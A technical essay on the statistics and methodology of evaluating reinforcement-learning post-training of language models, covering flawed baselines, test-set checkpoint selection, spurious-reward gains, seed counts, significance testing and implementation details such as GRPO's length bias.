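Even a precise score can understate a base model's ability, because the model has not been trained to follow the test's instructions. It may solve a problem but leave out the box that the grading program requires around the answer, or repeat itself until it hits the length limit. RL quickly corrects these habits because they reduce reward. The score then rises steeply, and a paper may report the gain as better reasoning.

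Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), compared the starting scores reported in seven widely shared RL papers with official figures and with the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was well below the reference figure. In quite a few, the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when tested correctly. This isn't a fully independent check, because Chandak, Goel and Prabhu didn't rerun the models, and Prabhu also helped lead the re-evaluation that supplies many of the reference figures.

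In one of the seven, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to about 73%. Training on another single problem gave 73.6%, the same as training on 1,209 problems. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, however, the untrained model scored 51.7%, not 36.0%.

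To find out how much of the gain came from formatting, Wang and colleagues ran RL with a reward for any answer the grading program could read, right or wrong. On the 1,209 problems, this alone raised the score to 65.0%, so 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained didn't require rewarding correct answers. The final version's abstract reports the remaining 8.6 points separately, as improvement beyond format correction.

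Wang and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, boxed or not. It gave the untrained model 35.8%, almost the same as the grading program, so a more lenient grader would not have raised the baseline much. The untrained model often never reached an answer, and up to about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. "Format" here therefore includes stopping in time, which matters to a user but isn't a new ability to reason.

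In the most demanding comparison, Wang and colleagues did no training and instead put the sail problem and a worked solution into the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, while RL on the same problem raised it to 79.2%. The prompt alone therefore reproduced 24.4 points of RL's 28.2-point gain. With the smaller model, it reproduced 23.0 of 36.8 points, a shortfall of 13.8 points, compared with 3.8 for the larger model.

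To show that RL improves reasoning, researchers need two extra baselines: the starting model with the best prompt they can find, and a model trained with a reward for format alone. If they also published the model's answer to each question, outsiders could spot unfinished or misread responses without retraining anything.

### Picking the best checkpoint on the test

Training code saves checkpoints regularly, and researchers often test them all. Reporting only the highest score overstates accuracy because that score is partly luck. Suppose a run stops improving early and 20 later checkpoints are equally good, with each score having an SD of 4.8 points from answer sampling. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 SDs above the true accuracy, which adds 9 points to the result. Averaging eight answers per question reduces this to about 3 points. The starting model is a single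 checkpoint, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

For each run, Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average over the same six benchmarks on which they reported results. Under this rule, training on the best single problem gives an average of 35.7% and training on the 1,209 problems gives 35.9%, the near-tie behind the paper's headline. They also list each run's highest score on every benchmark, which can come from different checkpoints, as an estimate of the upper limit. Averaging these scores gives 36.4% and 38.0%, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 1.6 points. Both rules select checkpoints using the test questions, so neither gives an unbiased comparison.

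The reward in the training log is a poor substitute for accuracy on a separate set of questions. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about runs on one or a few processors, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A small set of questions isn't much more reliable. In the same book, a ranking based on 36 samples changed order when the evaluation grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the larger sample cuts the standard error from 8.3 percentage points to 2.2.

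To avoid inflating a gain by picking the checkpoint with the best test score, researchers can fix the number of training steps in advance, or choose the checkpoint on separate questions and run the final test once. They should choose from as many checkpoints for the baseline as for the new method.

### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a large gain can be very weak evidence about the reward. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between versions. One version rewarded the correct answer, and another rewarded the answer that the untrained model gave most often. A third also rewarded that most common answer, but used only problems where it was wrong. The last two ignored what the answer was. One rewarded any response with a non-empty answer box, and the other gave the reward at random with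 probability one half.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Two other model families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. OLMo 2 still improved clearly with the correct-answer reward.

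Chandak and colleagues examined this case first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 49.4% in these experiments, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured its starting score at 64.3%. Relative to 64.3%, the model gains 6.5 points when trained with random rewards and loses 1.1 with the box reward. But this subtracts a starting score under one evaluation from a final score under another. A better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, so the comparison requires scoring the model before and after training under both evaluations.

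Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with several prompts, including the one from the re-evaluation, which raised its score to 61.6%. A paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that typesetters use as filler, raised it to 68.8%, a gain of 19.4 points with no training and nearly as much as random rewards produced. Format doesn't explain the pattern, because the grading program could read fewer of the answers after the filler text (84%) than after the re-evaluation's prompt (93%). In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledges that prompts make baselines hard to compare across papers, but maintains that its results hold under several prompts.

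Random rewards beat the filler prompt by 2.0 points, about one standard error on 500 questions, while correct rewards beat it by 9.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RL because the filler prompt was the best of five on the test itself. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that random rewards taught the model anything a prompt couldn't bring out, though the evidence that correct rewards did more is stronger.

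### Why noise can train a model

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and their average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of training on them to GRPO's clipping. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% since the rollout, clipping blocks updates that would push it further in the same direction. A token that starts at 0.02 can reach both limits, 0.016 and 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible to reach. Clipping can therefore limit decreases in the likely token's probability but not increases, so training on noise strengthens what the model already tends to do.

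In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. With random rewards, the share with code rose to about 96%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain, so other habits must also have changed. Repeating itself less may be one of them, because a reward for avoiding repetition also raised the score. Llama models wrote no code, and one OLMo 2 model nearly always wrote it but did better without it, so strengthening the habit couldn't help them.

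In a direct test with the clipping removed, random rewards gave no improvement on average. Some seeds still improved by chance, so a single run could have shown a gain or no gain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in the much simpler setting of a choice between two actions with equal average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, behaved as theory predicts.

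### Did the model already know the answers?

Another explanation is that the pretraining data contained the test questions and their solutions (contamination). Training would then only need to make the model more likely to recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable RL results to contamination and uses the same kinds of random and inverted rewards.

The two AIME exams fit this account. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. The 2025 exam came out after all the models in the study, and on it, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But Shao and colleagues suggest that the new questions may just be less like Qwen's pretraining data, and their other evidence is mixed. The model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark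 problems, which recall of exact answers can't easily explain. But when they retold a problem with a different story, the model stopped using code, which suggests that it had recognized the original wording.

Later work hasn't clearly separated the explanations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for layers in the network that switch it from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right after. This partly assumes the conclusion, since a model that had learned to reason better, or just to finish its answers, would produce the same pattern. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links clipping under random rewards to a change in how varied the model's outputs are. It used training data that doesn't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't rule out leaked test questions.

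Clipping and contamination can both contribute to the same gain, because clipping reinforces solutions the model already tends to produce, including memorized ones. Testing on questions written after the starting model's release controls for contamination but not for clipping. A run with random rewards and everything else unchanged measures the gain that the training procedure produces without information from the reward. Tests of any new reward on Qwen should include this run as a baseline. Shao and colleagues also advise testing on several model families, which addresses a wider problem, since a habit like Qwen's code writing can make a method look good on one family even if no test question has leaked.

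## How many runs does it take to show that one method beats another?

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain and the spread between seeds. Showing a gain of one or two percentage points often takes far more than the one to three runs that most papers report.

### From a few scores to an interval

Suppose three runs of method A score 62%, 60% and 61%, and three runs of method B score 60%, 61% and 59%. The means are 61% and 60%, so A leads by one point. Each method's standard deviation (SD) is 1 point. The SD calculation divides by the number of runs minus one because scores lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean.

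An average of several runs varies less than a single run, because lucky and unlucky seeds partly cancel. The standard error (SE) of the difference between two averages is

SE = √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )

where s is each method's SD and n its number of runs. Here that is √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82 points. The difference divided by its standard error is the t-statistic, 1/0.82 = 1.22.

With many runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured difference. With three runs per method, the SDs are so uncertain that the multiplier rises to 2.78, and A could be anywhere from 1.3 points worse than B to 3.3 points better. The p-value, which is how often two equally good methods would differ by at least this much, is 0.29. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or equivalently when the 95% interval excludes zero. This difference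 is not significant, but that doesn't establish that the methods are equal, because the interval includes gains of up to 3.3 points.

### Planning the number of runs

Before starting, a researcher can work out how many runs would probably detect a gain of a given size. The probability of detecting a real gain is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. At the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true gain Δ, so for 80% of them to pass that mark, Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. If both methods have the same SD, σ, and n runs each, the standard error is σ√(2/n). Setting Δ equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives

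n ≈ 16 σ² / Δ²

runs per method. The table applies the formula to a gain of one point. Its third column uses the t-test's larger multipliers.

| SD between runs (points) | Runs per method, formula | Runs per method, t-test | Total runs, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 34 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 128 |

Halving the gain you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. Verma, whose book covers RL on one or a few processors, uses a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points and calculates that each method needs 16 runs to detect a five-point gain, 44 for three points and 99 for two. Large gains need few runs. Three runs of each method were enough to show the 16-point improvement on Sudoku puzzles, where the SD was below one point.

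The σ in the formula has to be the standard deviation between complete, independent runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test, because neither includes the effect of retraining.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Suppose training contributes an SD of 1 point and the random sampling of answers contributes 2. The total variance is then 5, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 80 runs per method. Averaging 16 answers per question cuts the sampling variance from 4 to 0.25, which reduces the requirement to 20 runs. In one of Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format cut the SD to about a third and the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. However, the experiment then compares the methods at 4-bit precision, and their order could differ at full precision.

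### Why the formula is too hopeful for small experiments

With an SD of 0.5 points, the formula gives four runs per method, but a t-test with four runs per method would detect the one-point gain only about 65% of the time. This is because the formula assumes σ is known, while the t-test uses an estimate of σ from the same few runs.

A bigger problem is that researchers often use the SD from a small pilot experiment as σ in the formula. *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example in which a five-run pilot underestimates the SD by 40%, an error not far outside the ordinary range. The formula then gives 7 runs when 17 are needed. The paper recommends at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most language-model studies could run for the whole comparison.

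The same paper has examples of both kinds of error, from a simulated running robot. In one, two sets of five runs differed significantly (p = 0.031), although both used the same code for the same algorithm, DDPG. In the other, two variants of DDPG differed by 1,382 reward points over five runs each (p = 0.1). With ten runs each, the gap was 1,633 points (p = 0.0037). If the gap and standard deviations from the five-run comparison were accurate, that comparison had a 51% chance of missing the difference.

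To measure the false alarm rate, the researchers repeatedly drew samples from 42 runs of one algorithm, split each sample into two groups as if they came from different methods, and tested the difference. With five runs per group, bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed runs, gave a false alarm about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different standard deviations, was closer to 5% but still slightly above it. The researchers recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

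The t-test also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks, 100 times per task. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. That figure overstates the problem, because a normality test on 100 runs detects small departures that hardly affect a comparison of means. Two-peaked distributions are more serious. On a task of swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores were more than one SD from the mean. When such failures are possible, a paper should report every run's score, since a mean and an SD can hide them.

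### Three seeds of Cue-GRPO

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports enough detail to test a claim by hand. Its method, Cue-GRPO, modifies GRPO to give correct rollouts more credit for a rare approach and less for a common one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Cue-GRPO and with plain GRPO, then tested both models on 90 AIME problems, sampling 256 answers per problem. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

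They ran the main experiment with seed 42 and repeated it with seeds 7 and 123.

| | Pass@1 (%): Cue-GRPO | Pass@1 (%): GRPO | Difference | Pass@256 (%): Cue-GRPO | Pass@256 (%): GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 | 46.7 | 43.3 | +3.4 |
| Seed 42 (main) | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 | 52.2 | 47.8 | +4.4 |
| Seed 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 | 46.7 | 44.4 | +2.3 |

Each seed has a run of both methods, so we can use a paired test, which treats the three differences as the data. The standard error of the mean difference is the SD of the differences divided by √3. With three pairs, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side of the mean difference.

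| | Mean difference (points) | SD of differences | SE | t | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −1.8 to 2.1 | 0.79 |
| Pass@256 | 3.37 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 5.55 | 0.8 to 6.0 | 0.03 |

These runs give no evidence of a gain at pass@1. The main experiment alone would have suggested a gain of one point, and Cao and colleagues describe its results as an improvement at every number of answers, including pass@1. The runs also don't rule out a useful gain. If the SD of 0.78 is right, detecting a true improvement of half a point would take about 19 pairs.

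The evidence at pass@256 is better. All three differences are positive, and the interval excludes zero, though it includes both trivial and large gains. Cue-GRPO solved 3, 4 and 2 more of the 90 problems than GRPO. Cao and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B with a single seed and found the same pattern as in Qwen, with Cue-GRPO 0.1 points behind at pass@1 and 3.4 ahead at pass@256. They conclude that the benefit is most reliable when the model gets many attempts.

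But the result depends on the measure. Cao and colleagues mostly summarize their results by the average height of the pass@k curve up to 256 answers. On that measure, the three gains are 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63 points, which gives a t-statistic of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.11.

### What a shared seed can remove

Pairing helps when a seed that is good for one method is also good for the other. If r is the correlation between their scores across seeds, the variance of the difference is

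s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B

At pass@256, the SDs are 3.2 for Cue-GRPO and 2.3 for GRPO, and the correlation is 0.97, so most of the variation cancels when the scores are paired. An unpaired Welch test on the same six scores gives a standard error of 2.28, a t of 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.2. The significant result therefore depends on whether the pairing is justified. At pass@1, the correlation is negative, so pairing increases the standard error.

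A shared seed can give both runs the same prompt order and the same initial values for added weights, but their rollouts still diverge once training starts. Test answers are also sampled independently unless the researchers fix the sampling separately, which Cao and colleagues didn't do.

Their ablations, which remove or alter one part of a method at a time, suggest that using the same seed did little to make runs repeatable. For these experiments, they trained GRPO again with seed 42 and the same settings. The new run scored 37.8% at pass@128, compared with 41.7% for the first. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the gap between any two of the original three seeds, which scored between 39.1% and 41.7%. Some of the gap comes from sampling new answers, but it suggests that a correlation of 0.97 between different methods is partly accidental. With only three pairs, two unrelated sets of scores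 would correlate at least that strongly about 8% of the time.

The ablations also included a new run of Cue-GRPO, which beat the new GRPO run by 5.5 points at pass@128. The most likely explanation is still that Cue-GRPO improves results when the model gives many answers, but the paired interval of 0.8 to 6.0 is probably too narrow.

The case for pairing is stronger in the earlier comparison of VEPO with GRPO, where the gains were almost identical across seeds. Researchers should decide on a paired or an unpaired test before seeing the scores, because picking the one with the smaller p-value raises the rate of false alarms. If pairing doesn't reduce the standard error, it widens the interval, because with three seeds per method the multiplier is 4.30, compared with 2.78 for an unpaired test with equal SDs.

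### Resampling questions does not repeat the training

Many papers run each method once and apply a significance test to the results. The test compares the two models' answers question by question, and its p-value can be very small if there are enough questions. It treats the questions as a random sample but the two trained models as fixed, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

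Cao and colleagues did this for seed 42. Cue-GRPO produced more correct answers than GRPO on 29 problems and fewer on 15, a significant difference (p = 0.049). By resampling the 90 problems, they also found a 95% interval for the average gain of 1.14 to 4.09 correct answers out of 256, or 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points of pass@1. The differences for the other two seeds, −0.1 and −0.5, fall outside that interval. The interval can be used to judge whether the seed-42 model trained with Cue-GRPO would beat its GRPO counterpart on similar problems, but someone choosing between the two training methods needs to know what would happen in a new run.

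Jerge and colleagues compared models on 10,038 questions using McNemar's test, which is based on the questions that only one of two models gets right. They found p-values of 0.001 or below for their variant of GRPO. However, they trained most configurations only once, and they acknowledge that the tests "compare specific checkpoints, not seed distributions".

Error bars can leave out variation between training runs. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) add learned noise to the model's weights so that slightly different copies generate the rollouts. Their best version, C3PO, beat GRPO on the average of six mathematics benchmarks, by 1.05 points on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model (44.04% against 42.99%) and by 1.51 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (46.88% against 45.37%). The standard errors of these averages, between 0.35 and 0.51,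 come from sampling eight answers per problem. The Olmo gain is only 1.5 times its standard error, even before allowing for variation in training. The Qwen gain is 2.9 times its standard error, so answer sampling alone is unlikely to explain it, but seed variance still could.

### Many variants and the best of several runs

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a researcher tests 10 useless variants of a method independently, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 variants, as in one large test of DPO methods, the chance is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 variants needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it nearly doubles the number of runs required per method, from 16σ²/Δ² to about 30σ²/Δ².

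The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Cao and colleagues report pass@k at eight values of k, so the correction would lower the threshold to 0.006, and the p-value of 0.03 at pass@256 would no longer be significant. That is too strict because the eight scores are computed from the same answers and are therefore correlated. Naming pass@256 as the main measure before training would have made the correction unnecessary.

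Variants often share a baseline too. If the baseline's only run happened to score two points below its average, every variant's improvement is overstated by two points, and the agreement among variants looks like confirmation. A common rule is to give the baseline √m times as many runs as each of the m variants, or four times as many for 16 variants.

Ablations are often the weakest comparisons in a paper, because researchers run each variant once and look for small differences. Cao and colleagues compared three strengths of their credit rule and judged the middle one best. The three averaged 35.3%, 36.0% and 36.2% over the pass@k curve up to 128 answers, a range of 0.9 points. On the same measure, their two GRPO runs with seed 42 differed by 2.35 points. The gain of 3.55 points over the ablation's own GRPO run is larger than the difference between those two runs, but the differences among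 the three strengths could easily be due to chance.

Selecting the best run inflates a score just as selecting the best checkpoint does. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 SDs above the method's true mean, compared with 0.85 for the best of three and 1.54 for the best of ten. If the SD is one point and a researcher compares the best of five runs with a single baseline run, a new method that is no better than the baseline will on average seem to gain about 1.2 points. Giving both methods the same number of runs cancels the bias only when their spreads are equal, because otherwise the method with more variable scores gains more. It is safer to report the mean of all runs and release the best checkpoint separately.

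### Combining several benchmarks

Researchers who study game-playing had to deal early on with comparing methods using only a few runs on each of many tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) criticized the practice of ranking methods by their mean or median score across games without any measure of uncertainty. As a case study, they trained several algorithms 100 times on each game of Atari 100k, a benchmark in which the network gets only a short time to learn.

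"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 5, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 and 95, the interquartile mean is (22 + 24 + 26 + 28)/4 = 25, while the 95 pulls the ordinary mean up to 31.25. The interquartile mean uses more of the data than a median, so it varies less from one set of runs to another.

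A stratified bootstrap puts an interval around the interquartile mean. It draws runs with replacement from each game, as many as the game originally had, so that every game stays represented. It then recalculates the interquartile mean across all the games, and repeats the process thousands of times. With only three runs per game, the intervals came out too narrow.

This analysis changed some published conclusions. Earlier papers had presented two methods, OTR and CURL, as improvements on an older one called DER, but with 100 runs DER came out ahead of both. On the full Atari benchmark, the comparisons of M-IQN with Rainbow and of C51 with DQN also changed, and the researchers found further discrepancies on a robot-control benchmark and on Procgen, a set of computer-generated games. They also argue that fixing the seeds doesn't solve the problem, because a method can do well on the chosen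 seeds by luck. They prefer reporting intervals to labeling results significant or not. The Cue-GRPO results are a good argument for this, because two summaries of the same runs fall on opposite sides of the 5% significance threshold.

These tools need adapting for language-model research. Atari researchers train a separate network for each game, so runs on different games are independent. But each tuned language model is tested on all the benchmarks, so one bad run can lower every score. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole runs, with all their benchmark scores, or its interval will usually be too narrow. The interquartile mean also drops the worst quarter of scores, so if one run in ten collapses, it can hide the collapse, which a user of the method may need to know about.

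Tanaka and Mahmood add that an interval for a mean or interquartile mean narrows as runs accumulate, while the spread between runs does not. They report the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores to show how much a single new run may vary. Estimating those percentiles takes far more runs than most tuning studies have.

### When runs are too expensive to repeat

Agarwal and colleagues trace the habit of using few runs in deep RL to benchmarks needing more computation. Sixteen runs of a large model may be too expensive, but much of the published research uses smaller models. Cao and colleagues trained theirs on one processor for 8,000 steps, at 4.7 seconds per step for GRPO and 5.0 for Cue-GRPO, so a pair of runs took about 22 hours. Sixteen pairs would take about two weeks on that processor, or about a day on sixteen of them.

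For larger models, researchers can repeat the comparison at a small scale and then train the large model once with each method. If the gain is consistent over 20 seeds of a 1-billion-parameter model and also appears in the single large comparison, it is less likely to be a fluke. Researchers still can't reliably estimate the spread at full size from the small runs, because measured spreads show no steady relation to model size. The gain can also shrink as the model grows, or a long run can collapse in a way that short runs don't.

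Another option is to use the spread of a reference recipe that someone has already run many times. In the VEPO study, GRPO runs on 7-billion-parameter models had an SD of 0.44 points over six mathematics benchmarks. If C3PO and its baseline vary as much, variation between training runs gives their difference a standard error of √2 × 0.44 = 0.62 points. Including the error from answer sampling raises this to 0.93 points for Olmo and 0.81 for Qwen, so the two gains are 1.1 and 1.9 standard errors. Neither is significant alone, but the agreement across two model families is some evidence of a real gain.

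The borrowed SD came from only three seeds, so the true SD could be several times larger. It also comes from one recipe and one evaluation. A new method may be less stable than the reference, and a method that sometimes collapses will look stable if its one run succeeds. A borrowed SD is therefore better for rejecting a small gain than for confirming one.

A lab can also repeat only the baseline. With five baseline runs and one run of the new method, the new score has to differ from the baseline mean by about 3.0 baseline SDs to be significant at the 5% level, assuming both methods have the same spread. If the SD is half a point, these six runs would be enough to detect a two-point gain most of the time.

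## Why does the same algorithm behave differently in different code?

Running two programs with many seeds can show that one trains better models, but not which difference between them is responsible. Papers usually credit the algorithm named in the title, but working code contains many choices that a paper mentions briefly or leaves out, and some matter more than the algorithm. Henderson and colleagues noticed in 2017 that the final reward of a single algorithm depended heavily on which implementation was used.

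### How much of PPO's advantage came from PPO

Researchers developed PPO as a simpler refinement of TRPO, and PPO earned higher rewards on simulated robots. The usual explanation was that PPO clips large changes in probability. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared OpenAI's standard PPO code with the PPO paper and found nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or omitted. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, starts the networks from specially scaled weights, sometimes lowers the learning rate during training, and normalizes the robot's sensor readings. TRPO can also use nearly all nine additions.

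They therefore ran both algorithms with and without such additions, training at least 80 networks for each score.

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On the Hopper task, standard PPO scores 470 points higher than plain TRPO. Switching the algorithm first gains 99 points, and then including the additions in standard PPO's code gains the other 371. In the opposite order, the additions gain 423 points and the algorithm gains 47. In either order, the additions account for at least 79% of the difference.

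The results for the other two robots are less clear-cut. On Walker2d, switching to PPO first loses 56 points and the additions then gain 557, but if the additions come first, they gain 259 and the switch to PPO gains another 242. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beats PPO with them by 224 points, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Engstrom and colleagues' claim that the choice of algorithm hardly matters once the additions are equal is therefore too strong. But the original comparison of PPO with TRPO did mix two causes, and separating them required running all four combinations.

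PPO without clipping also did fairly well, scoring 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three robots. It was slightly ahead of standard PPO on Humanoid and 425 points behind on Walker2d. It had an advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of additions, while standard PPO kept the usual set. One reason clipping may do so little is that every ratio equals 1 at the first update on a batch. Clipping can only stop further pushes after a ratio has crossed the limit, so how far the ratio moves depends on the optimizer and the learning rate.

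In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with language models. They removed the ratio and the clipping from GRPO and trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems. The simplified method averaged 26.5%, 38.3% and 20.2% on English mathematics benchmarks, against 25.6%, 37.3% and 20.1% for GRPO. On Chinese mathematics, it scored higher than GRPO with both Qwen models but lower with the Llama model (26.6% against 30.1%). The tables have only one score for each model and method, so gaps of a point or less mean little, but the English results give no sign that clipping helped.

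An experiment like this is informative only if the code takes several updates on each batch. With one update, the ratio is 1 when the code computes the gradient, so the clipped and unclipped formulas give the same result. According to Hugging Face, TRL makes one pass over the rollouts by default.

### Three details in RLHF code

Practitioners began listing such details, as in *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) does the same for language models. It describes a reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 code, which trained GPT-2 models to continue a text in a positive or descriptive style. The new version was adjusted until its learning curves nearly matched the original's.

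The detail with the best evidence concerns Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by almost zero. OpenAI had used the TensorFlow library and the new version used PyTorch, and the two libraries add ε at different points in the calculation. Written in the same form, the divisors are

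TensorFlow: √v + ε

PyTorch: √v + ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ)

where v is a running average of the squared gradients, t is the number of the step, and β₂ is a setting that is usually 0.999. At the first step, √(1 − 0.999) is 0.032, so PyTorch's constant is about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. By step 1,000 it has reached 80% of TensorFlow's. With the same ε, PyTorch therefore takes larger early steps for weights with very small gradients.

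To isolate this effect, the team gave both optimizers the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards. After two passes, the model had drifted 6.4 times as far with PyTorch's Adam as with TensorFlow's (an approximate KL divergence of 0.0024, against 0.00037), and clipping affected 2.0% of tokens instead of 0.46%. Using TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch brought the drift back to 0.00037. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with both optimizers, but GPT-2 XL drifted much further with PyTorch's, and its KL divergence reached 17.5 in one seed.

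Another detail is how the code handles temperature. To generate text at temperature 0.7, the code divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. OpenAI's code repeats that division when it computes probabilities for training. If two possible tokens have scores of 1 and 0, the model picks the first 81% of the time at temperature 0.7, but training code that leaves out the division would use a probability of 73%. In an informal test without the division, the model drifted faster than expected and performed worse, though the post gives no numbers.

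The remaining detail is how the programs rescale rewards by their standard deviation in each batch. To calculate it, TensorFlow divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by n and PyTorch divides it by n − 1, the same discrepancy that appeared earlier in GRPO's advantages. In the post's example with nine rewards, a reward of 1.2 becomes 0.05 under one rule and 0.14 under the other. But the two standard deviations differ by 6% for nine values and 0.05% for 1,000, so the discrepancy is harmless in a large PPO batch. Lists of implementation details help find differences between programs, but they don't rank those differences by importance.

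### Averaging over 10 and 100 tokens

In GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage. The training code combines the losses of all tokens into one number, and programs do this in different ways. Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt, one with 10 tokens and one with 100.

The original GRPO formula averages the token losses within each response and then across responses. With two responses of 10 and 100 tokens, each token in the short response gets a weight of 1/(2 × 10) = 0.05, and each token in the long one gets 1/(2 × 100) = 0.005. Code can also average over all the tokens at once, which gives each a weight of 1/110 = 0.0091. A third option is to divide the summed losses by the number of responses times a fixed constant, usually the maximum length. If that is 200 tokens, every token gets a weight of 1/(2 × 200) = 0.0025.

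| Averaging | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per token | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Fixed constant | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Now suppose one response is correct, with an advantage of 1, and the other is wrong, with an advantage of −1. Per-response averaging gives each token of the wrong response −0.05 if that response is the short one and −0.005 if it is the long one, which is ten times as long. A correct response likewise gets a stronger push per token if it is short. Training therefore favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

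*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), identified this length bias. They argue that the averaging rule may have caused some of the growth in the length of responses from DeepSeek's R1-Zero during training. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

Equal token weights follow from the objective. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward is the advantage times the gradient of that sum, with no division by length. Dividing by each response's own length changes the direction of the step as well as its size, whereas a constant divisor changes only the size.

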